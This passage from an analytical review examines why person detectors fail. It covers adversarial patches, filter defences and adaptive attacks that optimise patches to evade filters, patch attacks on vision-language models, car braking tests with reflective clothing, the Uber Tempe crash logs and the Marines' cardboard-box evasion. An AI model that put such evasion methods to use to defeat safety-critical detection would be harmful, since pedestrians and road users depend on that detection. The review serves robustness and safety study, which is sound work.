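Training on varied samples was hardly better than training on a single patch. The detectors trained with patches also found people more reliably with a patch than without one. Bayer and colleagues conclude that these detectors use the patch as a guide. Every patch in the training images was on a person, so the detectors learned to treat a patch as evidence of a person and became worse at finding people without one. Putting patches on only 5% of the people removed most of this side effect. The detector trained on ten patches then scored 94 without a patch and 95 with one.

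The patches lowered the mAP of the original detector, trained on COCO, by 27 points more than grey squares did. For the copy trained on CrowdHuman without patches (first row), the difference was 1 point. The same patterns therefore made one detector less likely to detect a person, had almost no effect on a second beyond covering the body, and made others more likely to detect a person, although all had the same design.

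This strongly suggests that the training data determine how a detector responds to a pattern. The copies also started from different random weights, which could have contributed. But in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, a copy of YOLOv2 trained from scratch was still vulnerable to the pattern that fooled the original, so new starting weights don't always remove the effect.

The experiment is weaker as a test of defences, because the 375 patches barely harmed the new detector even before it had trained on any. The researchers also didn't search for new patches against the retrained versions.

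### Filters that look for something unusual

A filter leaves the detector unchanged. It looks for a patch in the image, covers it with a plain colour or a reconstructed background, and passes the result to the detector. Most filters assume that a patch differs statistically from the rest of a photograph, though they measure the difference in various ways.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, ICCV 2025) compared 11 defences on 11 detectors. It used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches and produced 94,000 test and training images. The table covers seven of the nine filters that offer no formal guarantee. It gives AP for people, averaged over the detectors, and takes the figures for clean images from the paper's supplement.

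| Filter | What it looks for | With patches | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | 92.7 |
| NutNet | Areas that a network trained on clean images can't rebuild | 76.5 | 89.4 |
| PAD | Areas whose content and texture don't fit their surroundings | 76.1 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | Resemblance to known patches | 75.9 | 92.7 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 86.6 |
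| SAC | Resemblance to known patches | 60.9 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | High entropy, meaning unpredictable pixel values | 58.9 | 87.9 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the detector | 56.7 | 91.0 |

The best filters restored much of the lost accuracy, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car, and it tended to misidentify people as patches in Zheng and colleagues' photographs of printed patches. The two defences with formal guarantees did worse than the best filters in a separate comparison, and their guarantees hold only within certain limits, such as on the number and size of patches.

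How unusual a patch looked was a poor guide to how it worked. Two of the attack methods produce patches that look like pictures of dogs. Undefended detectors kept an AP of more than 70 against these patches, compared with 34 against the 2019 patch, so they were much weaker attacks. But most filters barely helped against them. SAC raised AP by 18 points against the 2019 patch and by at most 0.2 against the dog patches. Even NutNet's gain fell from 38 points to between 7 and 10.

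Other researchers had attributed such failures to fine detail, which supposedly makes ordinary patches detectable but blends in better in natural-looking ones. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds, but they did find that the more abstract patches were statistically similar to one another and that the dog patches were less similar to them. Training a filter on abstract patches therefore gives it few examples that resemble a dog patch. The dog patches also show that effective patterns extend beyond the narrow family in the study of 375 patches, though some of the dog patches' effect must come from covering the body.

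Retraining the filters on the new images tests both predictions directly. Zheng and colleagues left out the patterns behind two early garments, the sweatshirts and the T-shirt from 2019. Adyolo, another of the nine filters, adds a "patch" class to a YOLO detector. The figures are AP for people before and after retraining.

| Filter | 2019 patch (in training) | Sweatshirt pattern (unseen) | T-shirt pattern (unseen) |
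|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 56.5 → 73.3 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 65.5 → 72.1 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 78.5 → 85.1 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Every filter improved but still did worse against the unseen patterns than against the familiar one. The gains were mostly larger for the unseen patterns, but only because the filters had done so much worse against those patterns to begin with.

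The variety of patches in the training set affected how well the filters worked. When SAC was trained on an older collection with 25 kinds of patch, it scored 45.1 against the T-shirt pattern instead of 64.5. NAPGuard got worse after training on Apricot, a set of only 1,011 photographs. Because the filters learn to recognise patches, these results are better evidence of what training data a filter needs than of why the detector behind it fails.

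### Attackers who know about the filter

The results so far come from patches optimised against the detector alone. An attacker who knows about the filter can optimise against both, as attackers did with Saha and colleagues' patch classifier. Zheng and colleagues found that this could defeat many of the filters, SAC most easily. LGS also failed, because the attacker only has to penalise abrupt changes in the patch, and smooth patches can still fool the detector.

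Jedi and Zmask were harder to evade because an attacker has to reduce the patch's entropy or the activity it causes inside the detector, and both changes made the patches weaker. Many patches therefore seem to work partly by causing strong activity inside the detector, but they don't need abrupt edges. This would be consistent with patches activating many features at once, as the theory of superposition suggests, but the experiment didn't identify the features.

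PAD also resisted, but a better search might have defeated it. PAD relies on a large separate model that the attackers couldn't backpropagate through, so they could only make the patch match its surroundings.

Li and colleagues attacked ten defences on Faster R-CNN, mostly filters and similar methods, with full knowledge of how each one worked. Against the 2019 patch, the best defence kept AP at 64.4, but LGS lowered it to 24.1, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector. Against the two clothing textures, AP never exceeded 6.0 with any of the ten. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with real garments, where one outfit defeated nine defences.

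Another approach is to keep changing the detector so that the attacker never knows its exact weights. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, generate a fresh set of detectors for each video frame by making small random changes to one base model. Training uses only clean images. They found that varying the weights was not enough to stop patches, so they also gave each detector a differently altered copy of the image. This suggests that patches exploit something more general than quirks in one set of weights, although detectors built from the same base could also share its quirks. Running ten detectors reduced the speed on a small onboard computer from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4.

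### Detectors trained on far more data

Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO, which take text prompts, build on models trained on collections of images with text many times the size of COCO. If gaps in the training data cause the failures, these detectors should fail less often.

More data has not prevented ordinary failures. In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Chhipa and colleagues (2024) tested OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO on degraded photographs and on pictures of objects lacking some of their usual shape, colour or texture. All three did considerably worse on these than on ordinary images. According to *SDDF* (2026), YOLO-World is also much less accurate on camouflaged objects than on the same categories in an ordinary dataset. Camouflage removes the contrast between an object and its background, so this failure seems to come from evidence missing from the image,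 which more training data cannot restore.

Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) provide the most direct comparison for adversarial patches in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They optimised a separate patch against each of 11 models, with full access to the model's weights, and pasted it onto the middle of a person. The models included small vision-language models, which return the coordinates of a box when asked in writing to locate a person.

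The test also has an unusually careful control. For each model, Liang and colleagues counted only the images in which it still found the person behind a grey square of the same size:

failure rate = people missed with the patch but found with the grey square ÷ people found with the grey square

This removes most failures caused by covering the body. A person counts as missed if no predicted box overlaps the true box by at least half. The first column of rates covers 331 everyday photographs, and the second covers 999 street images from Waymo, a maker of self-driving cars. None of the patches were optimised on street images.

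| Model | Type | Everyday photographs (%) | Street images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed classes | 78.3 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | Fixed classes | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed classes | 61.9 | 80.4 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Open vocabulary | 63.6 | 62.1 |
| Grounding DINO Base | Open vocabulary | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| YOLO-World | Open vocabulary | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 57.7 | 35.4 |
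| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55.2 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20.1 | 39.7 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 14.3 | 5.8 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9.2 | 9.6 |

Broad training evidently isn't enough, since several of these models failed more than half the time on everyday photographs. The low failure rates of the others are hard to attribute to their training data. YOLO-World used a confidence threshold of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the models with fixed classes, and a lower threshold makes it harder to hide a person from the detector. YOLO-World is also eight times the size of the two small YOLO models.

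The three vision-language models with the lowest failure rates on everyday photographs write their coordinates as text. The attack worked by making a model less likely to begin a box, but Liang and colleagues point out that these three have no single output that decides whether a box appears. The patch could only push the box to the wrong place. The low rates may therefore mean that the attack was poorly suited to these models. The rates also depend on how the prompt is worded. With the same patch but a different prompt, MiniCPM-V's failure rate rose from 9.2% to 42.7%.

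Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box more dangerous than no box, because other software can detect that a box is missing. It can do so only when a person is already expected. For a car on an open road, no box normally means that nobody is there.

Camouflage designed to fool object detectors can also fool multimodal language models, which have much broader training. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs so that they matched their surroundings and lowered a detector's score. They then asked multimodal language models whether the pictures contained a vehicle. On COCO photographs, accuracy fell from 87.5% to about 32%, although the attack had targeted only a detector, either Faster R-CNN or ViTDet. On aerial photographs, it fell from 96.3%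 to about 11%. The repainted vehicles were compared with unaltered ones, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from blending in and how much from features the detectors and language models share.

### Missing or misleading evidence

Masking a patch with a filter separates the effect of its pattern from the effect of hiding part of the body. The mask covers the same area as the patch did, so any accuracy it restores had been lost to the pattern. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, patches lowered AP from 92.7 to 30.7, a loss of 62 points, and the filter NutNet recovered 46 of them. Nearly three quarters of the average loss therefore came from the patches' patterns. The true share is probably higher, because NutNet misses some patches and sometimes masks harmless background.

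Patches can also make a detector report people who aren't there, which missing evidence can't explain. The supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes a pattern designed to make YOLOv2 detect a person. When the researchers pasted it into photographs without people, it fooled YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and, less often, Faster R-CNN.

Retraining can reduce the effect of misleading evidence but can't restore what a pattern covers. The 2019 patch still lowered the AP of the PBCAT version of Faster R-CNN by 18 points. In Tan and colleagues' tests, random noise alone lowered the AP of a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone by 7 points, so covering the body could account for a sizeable part of the 18-point drop. The rest probably comes from misleading features that remained after the training.

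The two causes are hardest to separate when clothing covers most of the body. A filter that finds the whole pattern removes the misleading evidence but also masks the wearer, so the detector has little left to recognise. After retraining, the detector can still use the outline, head and hands. This may be why retraining was the only kind of defence in Li and colleagues' tests that had much effect against the two textures.

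## Track tests of production cars

Reflective safety clothing can stop some production cars from braking for a pedestrian, even though it makes people easier to see at night and nobody optimised it to fool a detector. These cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, tests such systems on a track. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), AEB with pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads.

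### Three cars and four outfits

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs from 2023 for IIHS: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h at night while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or far side of the road.

The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a retroreflective jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with retroreflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and major joints. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, in this case the headlights. Street lighting at the crosswalk averaged 0, 10 or 20 lux. US authorities recommend 20 lux.

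Kidd and Spivey tested 24 conditions with low beams, covering every combination of two crossing directions, three lighting levels and four outfits. They tested two more with high beams, with the mannequin in black and no street lighting. They ran each condition up to three times per car, stopping early if the result was clear, for a total of 167 trials.

The Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in one of 53 (2%). The table shows the average percentage reduction in speed before impact in the low-beam trials. A value of 100% means the car stopped in time.

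| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda, none | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |

The Subaru scored 100 in every test condition except strips at 10 lux, where it scored 82. With high beams on and the pedestrian target in black clothing, the Honda slowed by 40%, the Mazda by 68% and the Subaru by 100%.

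Each figure in the table averages only about four runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It would be surprising, for instance, if more light really made the Honda worse at detecting white clothing. But the results for the strips were consistent, with neither car slowing at any lighting level. The clearest comparison is the Mazda at 20 lux, which slowed by 84% for black clothing and not at all once the strips were added. Without street lighting, the Honda didn't slow for any of the four outfits, so those results can't be used to compare clothing.

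### Why the strips might matter

Strips on the joints help human drivers because people can recognise a walking person from a few moving points. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the braking systems may have registered a segmented form rather than a complete human one. If so, the strips could have removed evidence of a person by breaking up the outline, or added misleading evidence by looking like something the detector had learned to ignore, such as roadside reflectors. The strips hide very little of the body, so they can't have worked by covering it, as a printed patch can.

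Kidd and Spivey offer this only as a possibility. Kidd could not explain exactly why the two cars struggled, according to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025).

Camera exposure is another possible explanation. Strips that shine brightly in the headlights might make a camera darken the whole picture, hiding the black clothing between them. The Mazda's results are evidence against this for that car, because the jacket has a much larger reflective surface than the strips, yet the Mazda slowed for it at every lighting level and slowed more than for black clothing at two of the three. Exposure remains a plausible explanation for the Honda, which braked for neither the jacket nor the strips but did brake for white clothing under street lights.

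The hardware may also be inadequate. Both cars slowed more with high beams, which suggests that their cameras weren't getting enough light. Radar doesn't need light, and two of the three cars had it. Kidd and Spivey don't say which two, but at least one must be the Honda or the Mazda. The strips should barely change a radar echo, so that car probably needed its camera to confirm a pedestrian before braking.

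Another possible explanation is the rules that turn a detection into braking. Unnecessary emergency braking is dangerous, so a manufacturer may require a high score, a detection in several consecutive frames or agreement between sensors before the car brakes. A modest drop in the detector's score could then turn partial braking into none.

The track test doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Kidd and Spivey recorded the cars' motion and filmed the road and instrument displays, but they couldn't see the detector's candidate boxes, its scores or the braking rules. A missing box, a box just below the threshold and a correct detection that the braking rules rejected would all look the same in their recordings. The training data are also secret. Construction workers make up about 4% of the pedestrian boxes in nuScenes, but we can't infer from that what data Honda's or Mazda's suppliers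 used.

Outsiders could still narrow down the possible causes with two tests. They could move the strips from the joints to random places on the clothing, which would change the shape but keep the amount of reflected light about the same. They could also replace the strips at the joints with plain white cloth, which would keep the shape but remove most of the glare. Neither test would show whether the training data caused the failure, because that would require someone with access to the model to retrain it on people wearing strips and repeat the runs.

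### What the Subaru result shows

"The Forester responded without any problems, so it can be done," Kidd told Streetsblog USA. The strips evidently don't make a pedestrian undetectable to every system sold in 2023, and darkness didn't make the other two cars' failures unavoidable.

It is harder to say what Subaru did differently. It may have trained its detector on images of more varied people, but the car may also have a better camera or a rule to brake for any solid object in its path, whether or not it recognises a person. Only the difference in training data would support the statistical explanation.

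The strips may have affected the Subaru too. It stopped in almost every trial, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. Its only collision was with the mannequin in strips, but this is weak evidence because six of the 26 conditions included strips, and a single random failure would have occurred in one of those almost a quarter of the time. Trials at a higher speed would be more informative.

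### Umbrellas, backpacks and snow

Earlier Canadian tests give more support to the idea that the outline matters. Transport Canada and its contractor PMG Technologies ran more than 1,000 track tests on 13 cars from model years 2019 to 2021. For each car, they found the highest speed at which it reliably avoided a standard mannequin. They then changed the mannequin's clothing or accessories, or the background, and usually repeated the test five times at that speed.

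All five cars tested with an adult mannequin that had a hat, dark jacket, bag and umbrella did worse than with the mannequin without these items. When only the hat and dark jacket were added, two cars did at least as well as without them, and two did worse. Four of five cars hit the adult mannequin more often when there was snow on the ground. Adding a scooter, which changes the outline less than an umbrella does, caused no extra collisions in the two cars tested with it.

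The researchers concluded that silhouette and contrast with the background were the main influences, and that clothing colour had no significant effect. The evidence on colour is limited. Putting a child mannequin in a pink jacket hardly changed when the cars warned, but a blue jacket made two of three cars warn later and crash more often.

The method also exaggerates the harm somewhat. Each car ran at the highest speed at which it had already succeeded, so a slight delay could cause a collision. Some cars would probably have done worse in a second round even under the same conditions.

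When the adult mannequin wore a hat and dark jacket and carried a bag, one car warned earlier than it had for the standard version but still hit the mannequin in all five runs. The car must have detected something in time, so a collision on the track does not prove that the detector missed the pedestrian, and the braking rules may be responsible.

### Newer cars and real workwear

Kidd and Spivey put their strips on black clothing, but road workers usually wear them on fluorescent orange or yellow. They left open whether the brighter background would make the human form recognisable again. The American motoring organisation AAA tested four cars from 2024 and 2025 for its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), again at 40 km/h, using a mannequin dressed in certified high-visibility workwear.

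By day, the cars avoided 95% of collisions with the mannequin in workwear. At night, the effect of the workwear varied by car, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Carscoops reports that the Honda Accord hit the mannequin in all five night runs, two more than with the mannequin in ordinary clothes. With so few runs, the difference could be chance. The daytime results suggest that unfamiliar clothing alone doesn't cause the failures, which also seem to require darkness or headlight glare.

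The German motoring club ADAC found a more general problem in October 2026. ecomento's *ADAC-Studie* (2026) describes night tests of six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. Like the Canadian researchers, ADAC tested each car at the highest speed at which it could avoid a mannequin in ordinary clothing.

All six cars stopped for an adult in a common safety vest, but nearly all detected an adult in standard reflective workwear too late or not at all. They also detected a child in dark clothing, but only the Mercedes detected the child when the child had reflective clothing and a school bag. According to Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí*, the Mercedes also had trouble with the workwear.

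The child test changed the clothing and the bag together, so the reflectors may not fully explain the result. The Canadian researchers had named a backpack as one of the most disruptive additions to a child mannequin, but their published results for it are inconsistent.

In dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, an ADAC spokesman says the club's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground cause the failures. This would explain why the cars stopped for the vest but not the workwear, and perhaps why the Mazda slowed for a reflective jacket but not for strips on the limbs. But low beams also shine most strongly on the lower body, so strips there would produce the most glare. The position of the strips therefore doesn't show whether the cause is an unfamiliar shape or a problem with exposure.

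ADAC attributes the failures more to the software that classifies road users than to hardware, and thinks updates could fix many of them. Auto.cz notes that cars with only cameras and cars that combine cameras with radar both failed, so no single type of sensor is responsible. But ADAC did not establish the cause in any particular car.

The manufacturers have not explained the earlier failures either. Mazda told Streetsblog USA that its engineers were already using the IIHS results to improve their systems. Honda called the testing "non-standard" and promised to analyse it closely. AAA tested a 2024 Accord, so the result doesn't show whether Honda has changed anything since.

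### Designing for the test

Honda's description was accurate. The mannequins in the standard IIHS pedestrian test wear black shirts and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night version of that test. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins, which have to look like a person to various sensors, may encourage narrow designs that work less well on real roads. They recommend testing with more varied clothing.

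Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, likewise says in Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) that carmakers are getting better at passing the standards, but that their systems are less effective in conditions the standards don't cover.

Tests with other vehicles as targets support this. Until the end of 2022, IIHS tested braking with only a car-shaped target, at up to 40 km/h, and by then every vehicle it tested earned the top rating. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports tests of five top-rated models with other targets. The cars warned of a collision in about nine out of ten trials with the standard car target, but only about seven out of ten with two motorcycle targets.

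Kidd points out that motorcycles are smaller and narrower than cars, which makes them harder for cameras and radar to identify. The systems also gave fewer warnings for a school bus and a fire engine, which small size can't explain. He suggests that the dimensions of very large vehicles confuse the algorithms, as we would expect if the detectors were trained mostly on ordinary cars.

The difference also appears on public roads. In police records of more than 160,000 crashes, front crash prevention reduced rear-end collisions with other passenger vehicles by 53% and with motorcycles by 41%.

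In 2024, IIHS added a motorcycle target and speeds of 50, 60 and 70 km/h to its ratings. The three models from the clothing study ranked in a similar order, with the Forester rated good, the CR-V acceptable and the CX-5 poor. IIHS (2024) reports that the CR-V stopped or nearly stopped for the motorcycle at the two lower speeds but didn't slow consistently at 70 km/h. The Forester avoided the motorcycle at the lower speeds and slowed by an average of 48 km/h before hitting it at 70 km/h. The CR-V did fairly well with a motorcycle but did not respond to a pedestrian in reflective strips, so good performance with one difficult target evidently doesn't guarantee it with another.

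Only three of the first ten vehicles in IIHS's new front crash prevention test earned a good or acceptable rating. By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 had earned one, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), although the motorcycle target was still the most common cause of lower ratings. The two groups contained different models, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but they suggest that manufacturers can respond quickly when a test includes a new kind of target. A system tuned to one dummy motorcycle might still fail to recognise a real one if a rider or luggage changes its outline.

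## A fatal crash and a military exercise

Track tests record how a car moves, but not how its software labels the object ahead. Investigators could examine such labels after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber gave the car's logs to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses them to reconstruct the last seconds before impact.

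### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, which used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The car was travelling at 71 km/h on a dry road with street lighting. Its software combined the sensor data and labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 metres away.

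| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Lidar | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Lidar | Along the left lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar | Standing still |
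| 2.5 | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Lidar | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software detected Herzberg and tracked her as an object until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

### From a label to a path

A wrong label did harm because the software used labels to predict where objects would go next. Each class had a typical goal. For example, the software normally gave an object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane. It then combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to predict its path.

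Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. An object labelled "other" also had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, Herzberg would have moved almost 8 metres during the 5.6 seconds, enough to make it obvious that she was crossing. But the system predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane only 0.1 seconds after the first "bicycle" label, in which time she would have moved about 14 centimetres. With so little history, the prediction depended mostly on the goal, which was wrong for someone pushing a bicycle across the road.

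Engineers chose these rules. Software that kept the earlier positions might have predicted the crossing even if every label had been wrong, and Uber changed its software to keep them after the crash.

### The missing crosswalk

Accounts of the crash disagree about why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB says this was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* concludes that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian except near a crosswalk. *Blind Spot*, a news item on the same investigation, describes the crosswalk as a feature the model used to classify pedestrians. If this last account were right, the crash would be a fatal example of the dependence on context that researchers found by moving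 objects into unusual scenes.

The NTSB's own description of the software doesn't fit these accounts well. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict from their speed that they would cross, as long as it kept labelling them as pedestrians. So the label must have been available away from crosswalks. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, contains the same two statements and doesn't reconcile them.

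More likely, the design lacked a goal for people crossing mid-block, which is an engineering assumption about where people walk. That would explain why the system might predict the wrong path for a correctly labelled pedestrian, but not why it labelled the lidar data "vehicle". Neither NTSB document shows that the classifier had learned to associate pedestrians with crosswalks.

Uber's test drivers also told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber's recordings therefore probably contained many jaywalkers, although we don't know how many were in the training data.

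### Brakes and supervision

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, the distance needed to stop is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² ÷ 14 ≈ 27 metres

The car was only about 22 metres from the point of impact. Uber also let the braking increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the full 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds.

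The car didn't brake even within these limits. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, it braked as hard as the limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

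Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 16 km/h before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it shows that there was enough time to brake, but not whether Volvo's detector would have recognised a woman with a bicycle.

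The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again with about 1 second left. Four nights after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer with a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

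The braking rules and the operator's distraction explain why a wrong label led to a death, but not why the label was wrong.

### How well the crash fits the statistical explanation

A person pushing a bicycle combines features of two classes, and most bicycles in traffic have someone riding them. A classifier trained on ordinary traffic might well give several classes similar scores for a person pushing a bicycle, and small changes from one moment to the next would then be enough to change the label. The sequence of labels in the logs appears consistent with this explanation.

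The labels could also switch like this if engineers had set the classifier's thresholds by hand, because any classifier can switch back and forth near a boundary. The NTSB doesn't report the scores for the competing labels, how the classifier worked, or what data it was trained on.

Every label in the timeline came from radar or lidar. Herzberg became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, after the software had changed her label several times. Even if the classifier was trained entirely on examples, most of its mistakes were about the shape and movement of a cluster of laser reflections. The crash is therefore only indirect evidence about detectors that work on photographs.

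Parts of the bicycle may have been misleading evidence, but they probably hid little of Herzberg. She had the bicycle on her left and the car came from her right, so her body was between the car and the bicycle.

After the crash, Uber ran a newer, September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data. It labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that moment. The sensors had evidently collected enough information for software to recognise a person despite the darkness. But Uber developed the new version after the crash, which its engineers had every reason to study. The version also contained many changes, so we can't tell whether better training data, new rules or a different way of combining the sensor data corrected the label.

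The crash is therefore weak evidence for the statistical explanation. The system mislabeled an unusual combination of person and object, as the explanation would predict, but nobody has shown that a learned correlation caused the error.

### Eight Marines and a robot

A story about US Marines describes a much simpler failure but is far less well documented. In *Four Battlegrounds*, a book about the competition for military AI, Scharre (2023) attributes the story to Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes much of Root's account.

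DARPA was developing a system to warn a squad when people approached. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they played a game in which anyone who touched the robot without being detected would win. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider.

Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, another two crept up under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of himself. Root said that the system didn't detect any of the eight.

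Scharre attributes this to distributional shift. The system "had been trained to detect humans walking", he writes, and its training had not included people who were somersaulting, hiding in a box or dressed as a tree.

### Missing evidence in three disguises

No one had optimised the tricks against the detector. They seem to have worked mainly by removing the cues of a walking person. A box, for instance, hides the outline and the limbs.

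The somersaults best illustrate the statistical explanation because the whole body stayed in view, while the upright outline and the movement of walking legs disappeared. People watching would clearly have recognized a person, so the information was there, but in an arrangement the detector had probably never encountered. The experiments with kneeling and bending construction workers also support this explanation, although the effect was much smaller.

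The box is a less obvious case because a photograph of a closed box contains almost no sign of a person. A human guard who saw only the photograph would miss the Marines too. A guard at the scene would become suspicious because the box was moving and the Marines inside were giggling. If the system judged each image separately, training it on people in more varied poses would not have helped. The system would have needed to use the movement, or to learn that a box in the open can hide a person, which would cause false alarms wherever there are boxes.

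The fir tree may also have misled the detector. Trees are part of the background in most outdoor scenes, so a detector could have learned to treat branches as evidence that no person is present.

### Why the story is weak evidence

There are no published logs or control runs from the exercise. The most important missing control is a Marine walking upright along the same route on the same day. Without one, we don't know whether the system was detecting anybody. A confidence threshold set too high or a sensor fault would have produced the same result.

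Distance also makes people harder to detect. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a standing adult 300 metres away is about 6 pixels tall, and few detectors would find anyone at that size. The Marines may therefore not have needed to somersault for the first couple of hundred metres. At 10 metres, however, the same adult would be 170 pixels tall, so small size can't explain how the Marines got close enough to touch the robot.

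Eight successes out of eight also give only a rough estimate of how often such tricks work. If they worked only 69% of the time, all eight Marines would still get through in about one of every twenty such exercises. The uncertainty is larger than this suggests because some of the Marines moved in pairs, and each pair was really a single trial. The published accounts describe the methods of only five of the eight.

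The Marines had also spent six days with the system and may have noticed what it reacted to. The exercise is therefore a fair test of the system against an inventive opponent, but it is a poor guide to how often the system would miss people who weren't trying to fool it.

Details have changed as others have retold the story. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) describes a week of training and 300 yards of somersaults. Futurism's *Marines evaded military robot hiding inside cardboard box* traces some of the early attention to a defence editor at The Economist, who posted excerpts from the book on Twitter before it came out. All these versions go back to what Root told Scharre, so they don't corroborate his account.

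Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023. A proper test of the system in the story would still have been simple. The Marines could have walked, somersaulted and crept under the box along the same route, several times each. DARPA could then have added somersaults to the training data and repeated the runs. If the system had then detected somersaulting Marines but still missed those under the box, the test would have separated the effect of unfamiliar poses from the effect of hiding.

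### What a single case can establish

A well-documented case can show that a type of failure happens and in what order things went wrong. The Tempe logs, for instance, show that the car did detect Herzberg. But one case can't show how often such failures happen, because that also depends on the encounters that ended well. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, but the NTSB does not report how many pedestrians they met away from crosswalks or what share of them the software labelled correctly.

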